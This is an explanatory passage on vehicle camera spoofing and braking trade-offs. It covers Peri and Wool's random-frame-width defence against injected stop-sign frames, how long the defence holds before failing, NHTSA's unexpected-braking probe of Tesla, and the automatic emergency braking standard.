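Some errors enter the video after it leaves the camera. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, studied an intruder who already has access to a car's internal network and inserts pictures of stop signs into the video. Their defence randomly changes the width of each frame by a few pixels. The system rejects a whole false frame if its width is wrong. If the intruder inserts only part of a frame, a wrong width usually distorts the picture too much for the detector to recognise the sign.

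This defence checks each frame separately, so it doesn't have to wait for repeated detections. With eight possible widths, the longest false sequence that escaped detection lasted 0.2 seconds, with a probability of about 0.2%. For signs inserted into part of a frame, the longest recognised sequence lasted 0.15 seconds. Peri and Wool compare this with the 2.58 to 5.25 seconds they say it takes to stop a vehicle.

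The researchers got the 0.2 seconds by rescaling their results to 20 frames a second, because the camera ran at only five in these tests. The result before rescaling was a sequence of four frames, which would equal the hit count in Apollo's tracker.

The figure of about 2.5 seconds is based on the assumption that the system must recognise the sign throughout the braking. Stopping from 35 mph at 6 m/s² takes 2.6 seconds, but the Tesla and Mobileye systems tested in 2020 needed only about 0.4 and 0.125 seconds to accept a sign. A car that then remembers the sign or holds the brakes can finish stopping after the picture has gone.

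The next table uses Peri and Wool's formula for runs of successful frames to show how much this matters. It covers false signs inserted into part of a frame, with eight possible widths and continuous attempts at 20 frames a second.

| Recognition time that the car requires | Frames | Average time until the defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 3 | 30 seconds |
| 0.2 s | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 0.4 s | 8 | 11 days |
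| 2.6 s | 52 | practically never |

The defence would therefore still protect a car that confirms signs as slowly as the 2020 Tesla, but not one that accepts them after three or four frames. It works best with a moderate hit count, and neither needs an extreme setting.

Peri and Wool note that an intruder who could also read the requested widths could defeat the method, and that cryptographically authenticating the video would be more comprehensive. Neither defense helps against a printed or projected pattern, because the camera records the pattern in a genuine frame.

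### What regulators ask for

US regulators deal with both sides of the trade-off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation of Tesla's braking after 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) listed 1,182 reports. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

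In its closing statement, NHTSA (2026) says that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The regulator thus judged false braking partly by how much it shrinks this gap, which depends on how hard and how long the car brakes.

The counts are encouraging but incomplete, since many drivers never report an incident. A carmaker could also reduce false braking by making its cars brake later for real obstacles, which would not be detectable from complaints about unexpected braking.

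A separate rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, covers braking that comes too late or not at all. It requires automatic emergency braking to work at up to 90 mph and to avoid collisions with vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a series of tests. At 90 mph, raising *H* from 4 to 10 would make the car travel 12 m farther before it began to brake.

In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. A strict hit count slows the car's reaction most in low light, because the detector misses more frames.

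A designer can reduce the conflict between filtering errors and reacting quickly by making the car brake in stages. For example, a car traveling at 30 mph could brake gently, at 3 m/s², after four detections and fully, at 6 m/s², after ten. It would then stop 19.6 m from where it first detected the object, compared with 17.7 m if it braked fully after four frames and 21.7 m if it didn't brake until the tenth. If the detections turned out to be false and the car released the brakes at the tenth frame, it would have slowed by 0.9 m/s, or 2 mph. This would pose little risk to a following vehicle, but a driver who felt it several times a day might complain.
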